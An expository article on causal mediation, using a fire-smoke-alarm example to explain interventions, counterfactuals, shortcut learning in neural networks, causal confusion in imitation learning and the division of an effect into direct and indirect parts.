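# Causal mediation in learned models: ensuring and testing that an effect passes through a chosen variable

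## What it means for smoke to mediate between fire and an alarm

In causal mediation, a cause affects an outcome through a variable in between, called the mediator. If a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure mediates the drug's effect. A bypass is any route from the cause to the outcome that avoids the mediator, such as the same drug's effect on blood clotting. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences study mediation to find out how a known cause produces its effect.

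The same question arises for functions learned from data, such as neural networks. A function may predict an outcome accurately even though its prediction depends on something other than the variable that causes the outcome. A small example can introduce the terms we need to state the question exactly. They come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

### Fire, smoke, alarm

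Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *The Book of Why*, illustrate mediation with the chain fire → smoke → alarm, where each arrow is a direct causal influence. Household "fire alarms" detect smoke, so the example assumes that fire affects the alarm only through smoke, and not through another route such as heat. The diagram therefore has no arrow from fire to alarm. If a fume hood removes all the smoke, the alarm stays silent even though the fire is burning. Adlakha and Kuo (2023), in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER*, a primer for physics-education researchers, add the opposite experiment, in which a fog machine fills the room with smoke and the alarm sounds whether or not there is a fire. In both experiments, the smoke is held fixed, so the fire has no effect on the alarm.

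The chain also leaves a trace in observational data, that is, in records of events as they occurred, with nothing set from outside. For someone who already knows whether there is smoke, news of a fire is no reason to expect the alarm more or less. Smoke "screens off" fire from the alarm, a pattern that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach first pointed out. It does not require a perfect device. Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a faulty alarm that responds wrongly 5% of the time. Among records with smoke, it sounds in 95%, fire or no fire. Invented figures for 10,000 days in a workshop show the whole pattern:

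| Fire | Smoke | Days | Days with alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 360 | 342 | 95% |
| yes | no | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| no | yes | 480 | 456 | 95% |
| no | no | 9,120 | 456 | 5% |

The alarm sounded on 86% of the days with a fire and on 9.5% of the days without one. But among days with smoke, it sounded equally often whether or not there was a fire, and the same was true among days without smoke. If F, S and A stand for fire, smoke and alarm, each 1 or 0, and a vertical bar means "among cases where", then for smoky days P(A = 1 | S = 1, F = 1) = P(A = 1 | S = 1, F = 0) = 0.95. Smoke is said to screen off fire from the alarm. Screening off is an instance of the causal Markov condition, which *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) defines as the condition that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not downstream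 of it.

Selecting the smoky rows of a table differs from removing smoke with a fume hood, and the two can give different answers. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoke caused both the fires and the alarms. In this "fork", fire ← smoke → alarm, fire and alarm are independent given smoke, just as they are in the chain, fire → smoke → alarm. Pearl and Mackenzie point out that no amount of recorded data can distinguish the two. Regression can't either. Adlakha and Kuo show that, for variables rescaled to a common spread, the coefficient of fire as the only predictor equals the correlation of fire with smoke times the correlation of smoke with alarm. When smoke is added as a predictor, the coefficient of fire drops to zero. Both results hold under either diagram, but the product is the true effect of lighting a fire in the chain, while the true effect in the fork is zero. An experiment distinguishes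 them easily, because a fume hood would prevent fires in the fork, whereas clearing the smoke does not stop a real fire, as Pearl (2019) remarks in *Probabilistic Reasoning*.

Screening off can also fail when smoke is the only route from fire to the alarm. For example, a power cut might disable the alarm and also stop the ventilation, so that smoke builds up. On a smoky day without a fire, a power cut is a likely cause of the smoke, and it would also have disabled the alarm. On a smoky day with a fire, the fire explains the smoke, so a power cut is less likely. The alarm therefore sounds more often on smoky days with a fire than on smoky days without one, even though fire affects it only through smoke. This difference would disappear if somebody filled the room with smoke every day, whether or not the power was on.

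### The chain as a set of equations

A structural causal model keeps such cases apart. It has one equation per variable, each giving the variable's value from its direct causes and noise. For the workshop:

- F := U_F
- S := f_S(F, U_S)
- A := f_A(S, U_A)

The sign := comes from programming and means assignment, so the right side determines the left but not the reverse. The U terms are noise, which covers everything the model doesn't explain, such as a dropped cigarette in U_F, burnt toast in U_S and a loose contact in U_A. For the faulty alarm, f_A returns S when U_A = 0 and the opposite of S when U_A = 1, which happens on 5% of days. The model produces the screening-off pattern if the noise terms are independent. Power cuts violate this condition because they affect both U_S and U_A.

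An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl writes this with the do-operator, where do(S = 0) means replacing the equation for S with S := 0 and leaving every other equation unchanged. This removes the arrow from fire to smoke in the diagram. Whether or not there is a fire, the alarm sounds on 5% of days under do(S = 0) and on 95% under do(S = 1).

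*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) distinguishes intervening, which changes the system, from conditioning, which only narrows attention to some of the cases. In the workshop, 360 of the 840 smoky days had a fire, so P(F = 1 | S = 1) is about 43%. But P(F = 1 | do(S = 1)) is 4%, the ordinary rate of fires, because setting S = 1 with a fog machine does not start fires.

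With interventions in hand, the definition of complete mediation is short. Fire must affect smoke, smoke must affect the alarm, and with smoke held at any value s, fire must make no further difference:

P(A = 1 | do(F = 1, S = s)) = P(A = 1 | do(F = 0, S = s)), for s = 0 and for s = 1.

Now add a heat sensor that trips in half of all fires, smoky or not, and let the alarm respond to smoke or heat, with the same 5% of faults. The route fire → heat → alarm is a bypass. Without the hood, 90.5% of fires set off the alarm. With the hood running, 50% still do, against 5% on days without a fire. Smoke now mediates partially: removing it takes away some of the effect and leaves the rest. (How to divide an effect into portions is a separate problem, with formulas of its own.)

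The definition says "any value" because a bypass can be hidden at some values of smoke. With the fog machine on, the alarm with the heat sensor sounds on 95% of days whether or not there is a fire, just like the plain smoke alarm. Someone who looked only at smoky days would conclude that fire affects the alarm only through smoke, because the bypass shows up only in clear air.

Whether an effect is direct also depends on which variables the model includes. Adlakha and Kuo note that one can in principle split any arrow into a chain by naming the steps in between. If fire also triggers the alarm through heat, but nobody measures heat, that path appears in the diagram as a direct arrow from fire to alarm.

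The fume-hood experiment also assumes that the hood implements do(S = 0), an intervention that removes smoke and directly changes nothing else. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell require that the model include any "side effects" explicitly. A powerful hood also draws off hot air, so in the building with the heat sensor it could block both routes from fire to alarm, and smoke would wrongly appear to carry the whole effect. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) treats this difficulty in general terms. A causal model makes testable predictions only after someone has specified which real action corresponds to which intervention, and when a prediction fails, the model or that correspondence may be wrong.

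### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl and Mackenzie sort causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns association, such as how often the alarm sounds on smoky days. Doing concerns interventions, such as how often the alarm would sound during fires if the hood ran all year. Imagining concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, if there was a fire last night, the room filled with smoke and the alarm sounded, we might want to know whether it would have sounded with the hood on.

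We can use the equations for the workshop with the plain smoke alarm to work out whether the alarm would have sounded last night without smoke. The alarm responded correctly to smoke last night, so U_A was 0. If we keep that value, replace the smoke equation with S := 0, and recompute A, we get 0, so the alarm would certainly have stayed silent. If we instead set S := 0 without knowing U_A, the alarm has a 5% probability of sounding, because we average over days with and without a fault.

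A slightly different alarm shows how the counterfactual answer depends on the equations. Suppose that the fault that makes it miss smoke and the fault that makes it sound in clear air occur independently, each 5% of the time. The frequencies in every record and fume-hood experiment would be the same as before. But last night's correct response to smoke would no longer be evidence of how the alarm would have behaved in clear air, and the chance that it would have sounded anyway would be 5% instead of zero. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the practical rule that evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. A theorem states the separation between the levels exactly.

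Pearl and Mackenzie use the example of a firing squad, in which a captain's signal makes two soldiers fire and either shot is fatal. An observer who sees the first soldier fire can infer that the second did too, but not if the first fired on his own initiative. After a normal execution, we can also conclude that the prisoner would have died even if the first soldier had held his fire, because the captain's order also acted through the second soldier, bypassing the first.

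### Functions learned from data

A learned function f_θ(x) takes an input x, such as a camera image of the workshop, and returns an output, such as the probability that the alarm is sounding. The output also depends on the function's parameters θ, a long list of adjustable numbers. To train the function, its designers choose a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the recorded outcome, and a computer adjusts θ in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training records. An ordinary loss compares outputs with recorded outcomes and has no term for how the function computes the output from the input.

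A neural network computes its output in layers. The first layer transforms the input into a list of numbers, and each later layer transforms the list from the layer before it, until the last layer produces the output. The numbers in between are called activations. People don't usually assign them meanings in advance, but a single activation, or a combination of many, may rise and fall with the amount of smoke in the input picture. That activation or combination is a candidate for an internal variable that represents smoke.

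A network is therefore a structural causal model, with activations as variables and layers as equations. It is much easier to experiment on than a workshop, because a researcher can read and overwrite any activation. All three levels of question apply. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but other parts of the network might be able to produce the same effect. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it harmfully complied. The answer holds for that one run and may not apply to other prompts.

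### Mediation in the world and mediation in the model

"Smoke mediates" can thus mean that, in the world, fire affects the alarm only through smoke. It can also mean that the trained model's output depends on fire, as it appears in the input, only through an internal variable that represents smoke.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses separate symbols for the true features of an object and the values entered into the algorithm. Inside the algorithm, the inputs cause the output, whatever the causal order outside. For example, fire causes smoke in a room, but in a network that detects fires from pictures of smoke, the smoke in the picture causes the output "fire".

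Smoke can mediate between fire and the alarm in the world even if no internal variable for smoke mediates between them in a model. For example, a function trained on images of the workshop with the plain smoke alarm, where flames are bright and smoke is faint, may learn to use the flames alone. It would then output 0.86 when flames are present and 0.095 when they are absent. Both numbers are correct averages for the records, but the function computes them without representing smoke. When the fume hood is on, the real alarm sounds in 5% of fires, but the function still outputs 0.86 for them.

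Some ways of explaining a model would hide this. Janzing and colleagues consider the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input, on data where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. They score the inputs with Shapley values, which measure an input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. If the calculation uses the correlations in the data, the ignored input scores 1/4 when both inputs are 1, because learning x₂ reveals x₁. The score is zero if the calculation intervenes on the inputs instead. If x₁ were fire and x₂ were smoke, the correlational score would give smoke half the credit for a prediction that does not use it.

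In the building with the heat sensor, part of fire's effect on the alarm passes through heat, but a predictor of the alarm can still be built so that the effect of flames on its output passes entirely through smoke. Suppose engineers build the predictor in two stages. The first estimates the amount of smoke in the image, and the second converts that estimate into a probability of alarm without access to the image. Flames in the image can then influence the output only through the smoke estimate. When a fire burns without smoke, the predictor returns about 0.05, but the alarm sounds half the time.

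Even in the two-stage design, the claim about the model holds only if the internal variable tracks smoke. If the first stage returned high values for flames in clear air, everything would still pass through the variable named "smoke", but that variable would not be tracking smoke.

Confusing the two claims has practical consequences. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes a model that predicts strokes. A feature may influence the prediction because of a spurious correlation, while in the patient the influence runs through other variables, so advice to change that feature could be useless. Which claim matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts loan applicants, who want to know why a model scored them as it did, with biologists, who train a model to learn about cells. An engineer who wants the alarm predictor to stay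 accurate while the fume hood is running has to know about both, because the effect must then pass through the same variables in the model as in the building.

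## Why a good fit to data does not fix the causal route

A function that predicts the alarm from flames can fit the records almost as well as one that predicts it from smoke, so we can't tell from a low loss which of the two we have trained. We usually can't work out what causes what in the building from the records alone, even when they show which inputs predict the alarm best.

### Four rules for one alarm

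Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when there is smoke, and a model predicts the alarm from two inputs, fire and smoke. The model might learn to predict an alarm when there is smoke, when there is fire, when there are both, or when there is at least one. If fire and smoke always occur together in the data, these four rules give the same answer on every record. More records of the same kind don't help, because none includes fire or smoke alone, where the rules would differ.

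Now suppose there are a few exceptions. Among 1,000 records, 490 have both fire and smoke, 490 have neither, 10 have only smoke (burnt toast), and 10 have only fire (a clean gas flame).

| Rule | Errors in 1,000 records | Loss per record, in bits | Fire, with the fume hood on | No fire, with the fog machine on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoke | 0 | 0 | right | right |
| fire | 20 | 0.141 | wrong | wrong |
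| both | 10 | 0.071 | right | wrong |
| either | 10 | 0.071 | wrong | right |

The loss is log loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes. For each record, it is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The table scores each rule with the best probabilities available to it, which for the fire rule are 0.98 when there is a fire and 0.02 when there is none. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 loses 1 bit per record. The fire rule's loss is 86% lower, even though it doesn't use smoke.

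A test on fresh records may miss the difference. In a sample of 100, there is a 13% chance that no exception turns up, and then all four rules make no errors. But with the fume hood on, the alarm stays silent during every fire, and the fire rule predicts an alarm for every one of them. Its accuracy on fires drops from 98% to zero. (Adding records from such days to the training data is one remedy, which a later section covers.)

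### What decides which rule training finds

When several rules fit about equally well, the choice between them depends on the learner. One influence is regularisation, an extra term in the loss that favours simpler functions. A common form penalises the sum of the squared weights, the numbers by which a model multiplies its inputs. Suppose that flames and smoke always occur together, and that both are inputs to a linear model, which adds up its weighted inputs. If both signals are equally strong, the penalty is smallest when each contributes half of the output. If flames are ten times as strong as smoke in the image, the penalty is smallest when flames contribute 100/101 of the output, or about 99%, because a stronger signal can produce the same output with a much smaller weight.

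*Sometimes less is more* (2026) takes two terms for this from earlier work by Hermann and colleagues. A feature's predictivity is how well it correlates with the label (the outcome to be predicted), and its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. Researchers have no agreed measure of availability, but one proposal is to test how well a linear readout can decode the feature from an untrained network. In the workshop, smoke is slightly more predictive than fire, but bright flames are more available than faint smoke.

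When two features are equally predictive, a network may rely entirely on the more available one. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation and averaging over several networks made no difference. The 2026 paper does find a way to make networks use the photograph, so the preference depends on the method of training and analysis.

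A model can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested this with a linear model and 1,000 training records. One feature always matched the label. A second, the shortcut, matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 features were noise. The model classified every training record correctly. When the shortcut was reversed to match the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

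The cause is how gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the parameters, selects among perfect solutions. A record's margin is how far the model's output for it falls on the correct side of the decision threshold. When a linear model can classify every record correctly, gradient descent on log loss tends towards the smallest weights, up to scale, that give every record a margin of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut adds as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the reliable feature, except on the roughly 100 records where the shortcut is wrong. The model gets those right by using the noise features, in effect memorising the records. Puli and colleagues prove that with a strong enough shortcut and enough noise features, combining the shortcut with memorisation needs smaller weights than any solution that relies more on the reliable feature. Adding a penalty on squared weights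 did not remove the problem.

One proposed remedy for shortcut learning is a loss that stops rewarding a margin once it passes a threshold, which pushes all records towards the same margin. This reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks. However, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds shortcut learning under squared-error loss too, where large margins bring no advantage, so the preference for large margins can't be the only cause.

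The amount of data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as an attempt to describe the data in as few bits as possible. Their ideal learner chooses the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of records, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per record that the rule costs compared with the true probabilities. In the workshop, D is 0.141 for the fire rule and 0 for the smoke rule. Suppose that it takes 500 more bits to describe how to recognise faint smoke than how to recognise flames. Then the learner prefers the fire rule up to about 3,500 records and the smoke rule beyond that. If fire and smoke always occur together, D is zero for both rules, and the fire rule wins however many records there are. Marty and colleagues compared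 this ideal learner with real networks on images of handwritten digits, and the networks moved from one feature to another along the same path.

### Arrows that the records cannot orient

Suppose training does find the smoke rule. The predictor's output then depends on smoke, but the records may still not show whether smoke causes the alarm.

Recorded data cannot distinguish the chain fire → smoke → alarm from the fork fire ← smoke → alarm, because both can give the same probability for every combination of the three variables. The chain gives this probability as P(F)·P(S | F)·P(A | S), and the fork gives it as P(S)·P(F | S)·P(A | S). In both cases, the first two factors multiply to P(F, S). For fires with smoke in the previous section's workshop records, the chain gives 0.04 × 0.9 and the fork gives 0.084 × 0.43, and both equal 0.036. The same step turns the fork into the reversed chain,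 alarm → smoke → fire. All three diagrams imply that fire and alarm are independent given smoke, and they imply no other independence, so statisticians call them Markov equivalent. Each also needs five probabilities to specify, so preferring simpler models doesn't help to choose among them.

The workshop data do rule out the collider, fire → smoke ← alarm. Under that diagram, fires and alarms would be unrelated overall and become related once we looked only at smoky days. In the workshop, however, the alarm sounded far more often on days with a fire.

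The essay *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal* uses a larger example, with records of rain, a sprinkler, and whether the pavement was wet and slippery. A standard procedure for drawing a diagram from such records gives different arrows depending on which variable comes first. In one diagram, rain makes the pavement wet, and in another, wet pavement causes rain. Both diagrams reproduce the records exactly, including a 1/4 chance of rain. They differ only in what they predict about interventions. Under the second diagram, keeping the pavement dry with a tarpaulin would make rain less likely.

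A commenter on the essay points out that the sensible diagram needs eight numbers and the absurd one needs nine, so simplicity favours the right answer even without an experiment. Another commenter renames the variables to camping, swimming, s'mores and tiredness, which makes the nine-number diagram the plausible one for the same records. Simplicity is some evidence about causes, but it can favour the wrong diagram.

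A hidden common cause can mislead even someone who knows the order of events. Suppose that the alarm no longer responds to smoke, but an electrical short fills the room with smoke and also trips the alarm's circuit. In 1,000 days there are 90 shorts, each with smoke and an alarm, and 10 other days with smoke from burnt toast and no alarm. The alarm sounds on 90% of smoky days and never on clear ones, and a predictor that uses smoke is right on 99% of days. Yet the alarm would sound on the same 9% of days under do(S = 0) and do(S = 1). Every prediction depends on smoke, while smoke has no effect on the real alarm. (Hidden causes of this kind also distort estimates of how much of an effect a mediator carries.)

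The error can reverse the sign of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if doctors gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would if they gave it to no one. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease that nobody records. These patients tend to show a symptom for which doctors prescribe the drug, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else.

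### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that records leave causal questions open in almost every system. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining, which they call layers 1, 2 and 3. Let M* be the structural causal model that generated the data, with finitely many observed variables, finitely many values for each, and no causal loops. For i < j, layer j "collapses" to layer i if every structural causal model over the same observed variables that agrees with M* on all of layer i also agrees with it on all of layer j. The theorem is:

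The set of structural causal models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero, under a suitable encoding that counts models agreeing on layer 3 as one.

Lebesgue measure generalises length and volume, so if we drew M* at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero. For layers 1 and 2, a collapse is impossible, because whatever M* is, some other model produces the same observational data but gives a different result for some intervention.

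Two models from the same work show how this can happen. Both use two independent fair coins, U₁ and U₂, for each patient. In the first model, one coin determines whether the patient gets a treatment and the other determines whether the patient recovers. In the second, patients get the treatment when the coins match. Patients with U₁ = 1 recover with or without it. The treatment would also cure patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, but they never get it in the records because their coins don't match. Both models produce each combination of treatment and recovery a quarter of the time. If doctors treated everyone, half the patients would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

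Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. A failure to collapse means that the records leave at least one question about interventions open, not necessarily all of them. The theorem also assumes that we know nothing beyond the records, and assumptions about the causal diagram can supply the missing information.

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, ask whether neural networks escape the theorem, since a large enough network can approximate any function. They define a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which each equation is a neural network and each noise term is uniform between 0 and 1. Two variables may share a noise term, which represents a hidden common cause. Two results separate what such a model can express from what it can learn:

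- **Expressiveness.** For every structural causal model M*, there is a neural causal model that agrees with it on all three layers.
- **Learnability.** Say that layer j of neural causal models collapses to layer i, relative to M*, if every neural causal model that agrees with M* on layer i also agrees on layer j. The set of models M* for which this happens has measure zero.

Some setting of the networks' parameters represents the workshop correctly, including every effect of the hood and the fog machine. But other settings fit the observational data just as well and get those effects wrong. Training on that data alone gives no basis for choosing the correct setting, even with more layers or more records.

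A known causal diagram supplies some of the information that the data lack. Xia and colleagues build the diagram into the model by giving each variable's network only that variable's direct causes as inputs and by sharing noise only where the diagram allows a hidden common cause. If the diagram has no arrow from fire to alarm, smoke is the only observed input to the alarm's network, so the network cannot express the "fire", "both" or "either" rules.

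An effect can be learned only if it is identifiable, meaning that the diagram and the observational data determine it uniquely. If it is, any neural causal model that respects the diagram and matches the data gives the right answer when we replace the equation of the variable we intervene on. If there are no hidden common causes, every effect is identifiable. These results assume that every combination of values has nonzero probability, which is false if fire and smoke always coincide.

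If a hidden variable affects both smoke and the alarm, the effect of smoke on the alarm is not identifiable, but the effect of fire on the alarm still is, because nothing hidden affects both fire and the alarm. Xia and colleagues test whether an effect is identifiable by training two models to match the data, one while making the effect as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. If both models give the same effect, it is identifiable and that is its value. The procedure assumes that the causal diagram is correct, which observational data can't fully confirm.

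### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Robotics researchers met this problem in behavioural cloning, where a network learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert could observe, and then acts on its own predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images including the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that relies on the light can predict braking in the recordings, but it fails to brake on the road, because the light now comes on only after the network itself brakes.

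To test this, they trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations of two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small digit on the screen. Experts often repeat an action, so this extra input helped predict the demonstrations. All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. But when the networks performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input had the lower held-out loss but still scored worse.

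De Haan and colleagues see the same pattern in an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues. Adding the car's past positions lowered held-out perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834, but it also cut the distance driven from 269 to 145 and raised collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. Causal confusion would explain this, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the history the network relied on.

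Their remedy used interventions. They trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the simulated environment, and kept those that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, this picked out the true causes within tens of trials. The method needs inputs that separate the possible causes, and its results got worse when the researchers mixed the inputs of one task together. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) adds that the tests were simplified, since the misleading variable had been added by hand.

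Later work has sought interventions that are easier to carry out. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary only the state in which a task begins, so they do not need to consult the expert again. But the problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving systems that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore the instruction. It reports that nobody has shown that a fix for one of these cases works for another.

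Some researchers instead blame covariate shift, in which a machine's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the demonstrations. The two explanations are compatible. De Haan and colleagues treat the confusion as an effect of such a shift, because a network that relies on the brake light does well until it has to control the brakes itself.

### Doing without one's own interventions

A learner usually needs interventional data to find the causal route, but it doesn't always have to intervene itself, and sometimes ordinary variation is enough. If someone leaves a window open on some days for reasons unrelated to fires or the state of the alarm, and this clears the smoke without otherwise affecting the alarm, those days are as informative as days with the hood on.

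Knowing part of the causal structure can also help determine the rest. If we know that fire causes smoke, and there are no hidden common causes, the correlation between fires and alarms shows that smoke causes the alarm rather than the reverse. This requires a lot of data when the effects are weak. If fire and smoke have a correlation of 0.1, and so do smoke and the alarm, the chain implies a correlation of 0.01 between fire and the alarm. A correlation that small reaches twice its standard error only with about 40,000 records.

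Differences between places can also expose a shortcut. Suppose that a second workshop has better ventilation, so that only half its fires produce smoke. The smoke rule works in both buildings, while the fire rule is correct for 98% of fires in the first and 50% in the second. But pooling the records does not always prevent shortcuts. Marty and colleagues point out that a learner may recognise the building from the background and use whatever shortcut works there. Such a rule takes many bits to describe, so it is worth using only with a lot of data. They therefore predict that in some cases more data first rules out a simple shortcut and later makes a complicated one worthwhile.

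A learner can also get interventional data from other people's experiments, for example by reading a paper that reports one. Pearl has argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data remains at the level of seeing, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational."

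A network learned to imitate an expert that faced a new system of five linked variables in each episode. The expert first set each variable in turn and observed the results, then used them to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training data, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The network ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of correlation-based strategies were. It had learned how to find causes without acting during training, although it had to intervene during the test.

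Verbal explanations can also influence which property a model relies on. In another task, the rewarded object in training always stood out in colour, shape and texture, so the reward could not show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape or texture went on to choose by the property mentioned when different objects stood out in each property. A wrong explanation would presumably have led them to choose by the wrong property. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, could apply an experimental strategy to a property that had never been the relevant one in its four worked examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues note that their causal systems were small and had no loops, and that confounding remains a difficulty for passive learners.

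Richens and Everitt (2024) ask, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, what must be true of an agent that already copes with changes in its environment. Suppose an agent bets on whether the alarm will sound during a fire, every fire produces smoke, and the agent knows the hood will be on with probability q. If fire acts only through smoke, the alarm sounds with probability 1 − q, and the agent should switch its bet to silence once q exceeds 0.5. If a heat sensor also sets off the alarm in 20% of fires, the probability is 1 − 0.8q, and the agent should switch at 0.625. An observer who sees only the bets can work out the strength of the bypass from the value of q at which they switch.

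Richens and Everitt turn this idea into a theorem that covers almost all decision problems in which the agent's choice doesn't affect the environment and the best choice depends on how the environment behaves. In these problems, the agent's optimal choices under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything upstream of its goal. A local intervention sets or transforms one variable without regard to the others. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered probabilities are approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment, which is what "mediation" means in the title.

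This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's best choices under interventions are themselves facts about interventions. Richens and Everitt do not show that ordinary training produces such an agent. They point out that if the training data don't identify the causal model, the agent can't learn it and can't be robust in this sense. The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. If it copes with fewer changes, its choices may be enough to recover only part of the diagram. A fully robust agent's causal model can be recovered from its choices, but their theorem does not identify any activation inside the agent that represents smoke.

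## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a mediator

When an alarm responds to heat as well as smoke, smoke carries only part of fire's effect on the alarm. We can measure that part in several ways, which can give different numbers for the same alarm. Most of them also require more than an experiment with randomly lit fires.

### Dividing one effect

Suppose that there is smoke on 90% of days with a fire and on 10% of days without one. The probability that the alarm sounds depends on both:

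| | No smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fire | 0.3 | 0.9 |

We assume for now that the noise terms for fire, smoke and alarm are independent, so no hidden cause affects more than one of them.

Let S(f) be the smoke that a given day would have if we set fire to f. Let A(f, s) be 1 if the alarm would sound that day with fire set to f and smoke set to s, and 0 if it would not. We can put one inside the other. A(1, S(0)) is the alarm's response to a fire when the smoke stays as it would have been without the fire. With E for the average over days, there are four combinations:

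- E[A(0, S(0))] = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- E[A(1, S(1))] = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84
- E[A(1, S(0))] = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36
- E[A(0, S(1))] = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

The first two describe ordinary days without and with a fire. The other two mix a fire with the smoke of a day without one, or the reverse. The effects are differences between such averages:

| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
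| Total | E[A(1, S(1))] − E[A(0, S(0))] | 0.76 |
| Controlled direct, at smoke level s | E[A(1, s)] − E[A(0, s)] | 0.3 in clear air, 0.1 in smoke |
| Pure direct | E[A(1, S(0))] − E[A(0, S(0))] | 0.28 |
| Pure indirect | E[A(0, S(1))] − E[A(0, S(0))] | 0.64 |
| Total indirect | E[A(1, S(1))] − E[A(1, S(0))] | 0.48 |
| Interaction | total − pure direct − pure indirect | −0.16 |

The controlled direct effect is measured with smoke held at one level on every day, and the pure direct effect with each day's smoke at the level it would have had anyway. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), illustrates the difference with a drug that works only when taken with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug has no pure direct effect on this patient, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. But it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor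 gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug. There is no "controlled indirect effect", because holding variables fixed can't remove a direct arrow from cause to outcome.

The interaction is negative because smoke and heat partly duplicate each other. Smoke raises the probability of an alarm by 0.8 when there is no fire but only by 0.6 when there is one, since heat would have set off some of those alarms anyway. A fire makes smoke more likely by 0.8, so the interaction is (0.6 − 0.8) × 0.8 = −0.16. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a finer division, due to VanderWeele, in which this term is called the mediated interaction. The division also splits the pure direct effect of 0.28 into the controlled direct effect in clear air, 0.3, and a "reference interaction" of −0.02, which comes from smoke that is present without a fire.

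Interaction can even make up the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then works with it to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on the disease without the other, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

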